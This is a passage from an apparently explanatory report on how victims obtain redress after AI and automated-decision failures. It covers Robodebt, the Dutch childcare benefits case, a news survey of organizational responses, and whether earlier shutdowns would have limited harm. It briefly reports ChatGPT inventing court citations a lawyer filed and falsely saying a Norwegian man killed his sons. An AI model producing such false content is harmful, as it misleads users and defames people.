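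Proof of loss is more complicated. The victim may be the only person who knows that a debt led to an eviction or a breakdown. One objector to the Australian settlement pointed out that people in severe hardship often have no medical records because they could not afford to see a doctor. Beach thought it fair to ask for evidence from people who had never paid anything toward the debt, since their loss was not obvious. It is reasonable for the organization to have to prove that its decision was right, and for the victim to have to provide evidence only of losses above a flat payment.

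### What organizations reportedly do after an AI incident

Most AI incidents never lead to a public inquiry. A survey of news reports by Popchanovska and colleagues gives a broader but much shallower view. They sort responses to incidents into 32 types in eight categories. Four categories come from an earlier list of ways to reduce AI risks: governance, technical safeguards, operations and transparency. They added restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial.

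The language model could not extract a response from 2,803 of the 9,705 entries. The table covers the 6,893 entries that the researchers classified. Each range shows the lowest and highest figures across the three databases, and one entry can count in several rows.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries | Why the figure may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated the incident | 30–43% | Includes investigations that were only announced |
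| Faced action by courts, police or regulators | 34–45% | Lawsuits and official orders make news |
| Restricted the system or its use | 20–25% | Companies can make small changes without telling anyone |
| Paid money or faced market restrictions | 13–16% | Includes sales bans as well as compensation |
| Denied responsibility or refused to act | 3–4% | Silence rarely produces an article |

Compensation was reported in fewer than one in six of these entries. The share would be lower if it included entries with no reported response and excluded bans on sales. But companies may refund customers privately, without news coverage.

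The denial figure is probably the least reliable. Robodebt continued for years partly because the government kept quietly accepting defeat in individual cases, and a search for public denials would have missed that. The labels also depend on judgment. When two people independently labeled 300 entries, about 66% of the labels assigned by either person were assigned to the same entry by both. The language model's labels matched each person's somewhat more closely than the two people's labels matched each other.

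### Quick redress in court

Redress can be fast when the error is easy to check and somebody has clearly accepted responsibility for the work. In 2025, a Utah court penalized a lawyer for filing a document that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The court ordered the lawyer to pay the other side's legal fees, refund the client and donate US$1,000 to a legal nonprofit. The law firm dismissed the clerk who had prepared the document.

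The opposing side could find the error by looking up the citations. The court already had both parties before it, and it did not need to find out why ChatGPT had invented a case, because lawyers are responsible for what they file.

The tribunal in the Air Canada case took a similar approach when it rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$812. If the tribunal had accepted the argument, the passenger would have had a claim only against software with no money.

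Liability is less settled when a model's developer has made no promise to the person harmed. ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. OpenAI later changed the product so that it searches current news articles. A digital rights group complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on the man's behalf, but Popchanovska and colleagues found no report of a decision or a fine.

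### Would a faster stop have prevented most of the harm?

People who want better off switches could argue that redress is slow and incomplete whatever anyone does, so the best way to protect victims is to stop the system sooner. The dates of the warnings allow a rough test of this argument. In the table, the count ends in November 2019 for Robodebt, when the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and in October 2019 for the Dutch case, when the court abandoned the strict rule.

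| Warning | Date | Time until the practice ended |
|---|---|---|
| Australian government lawyers question averaging | Late 2014 | About 5 years |
| Robodebt's faults are apparent, according to the Royal Commission | Start of 2017 | 34 months |
| Australian Ombudsman recommends improvements | April 2017 | 31 months |
| Dutch tax authority's legal adviser recommends compensation | March 2017 | 31 months |
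| Dutch Ombudsman recommends compensation | August 2017 | 26 months |

Robodebt ran for about 52 months, 34 of them after the start of 2017. If it had created debts at a steady rate, stopping it at the start of 2017 would have prevented about 65% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the scheme began as a pilot and expanded later. Stopping it at the first warning would have prevented all the debts. So the argument is right that an earlier stop would have prevented most of the harm.

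But better technology would not have made the department stop sooner. The department owned the computers and could have stopped sending letters on any working day. In terms of the earlier delay calculation, nearly all the lost time went into deciding, and some officials misled the people who might have decided differently.

A deadline might have helped more. The Royal Commission recommended that when the Department of Social Services receives draft legal advice, it should either finalize the advice within three months or record why it will not. If that rule had applied to the advice of late 2014, officials would have had to confront the legal problem before the first debt letters went out. Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, it prevents people from letting a warning lapse by doing nothing.

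In the Netherlands, switching off the risk model in March 2017 would have achieved less. It would have spared some parents an investigation, but officials could still have investigated others through their childcare agencies, and they would have applied the same strict rule to everyone they investigated. Some of the parents in Palmen's memo had lost their benefits in 2014, so they had gone about three years without the money by the time of the first warning.
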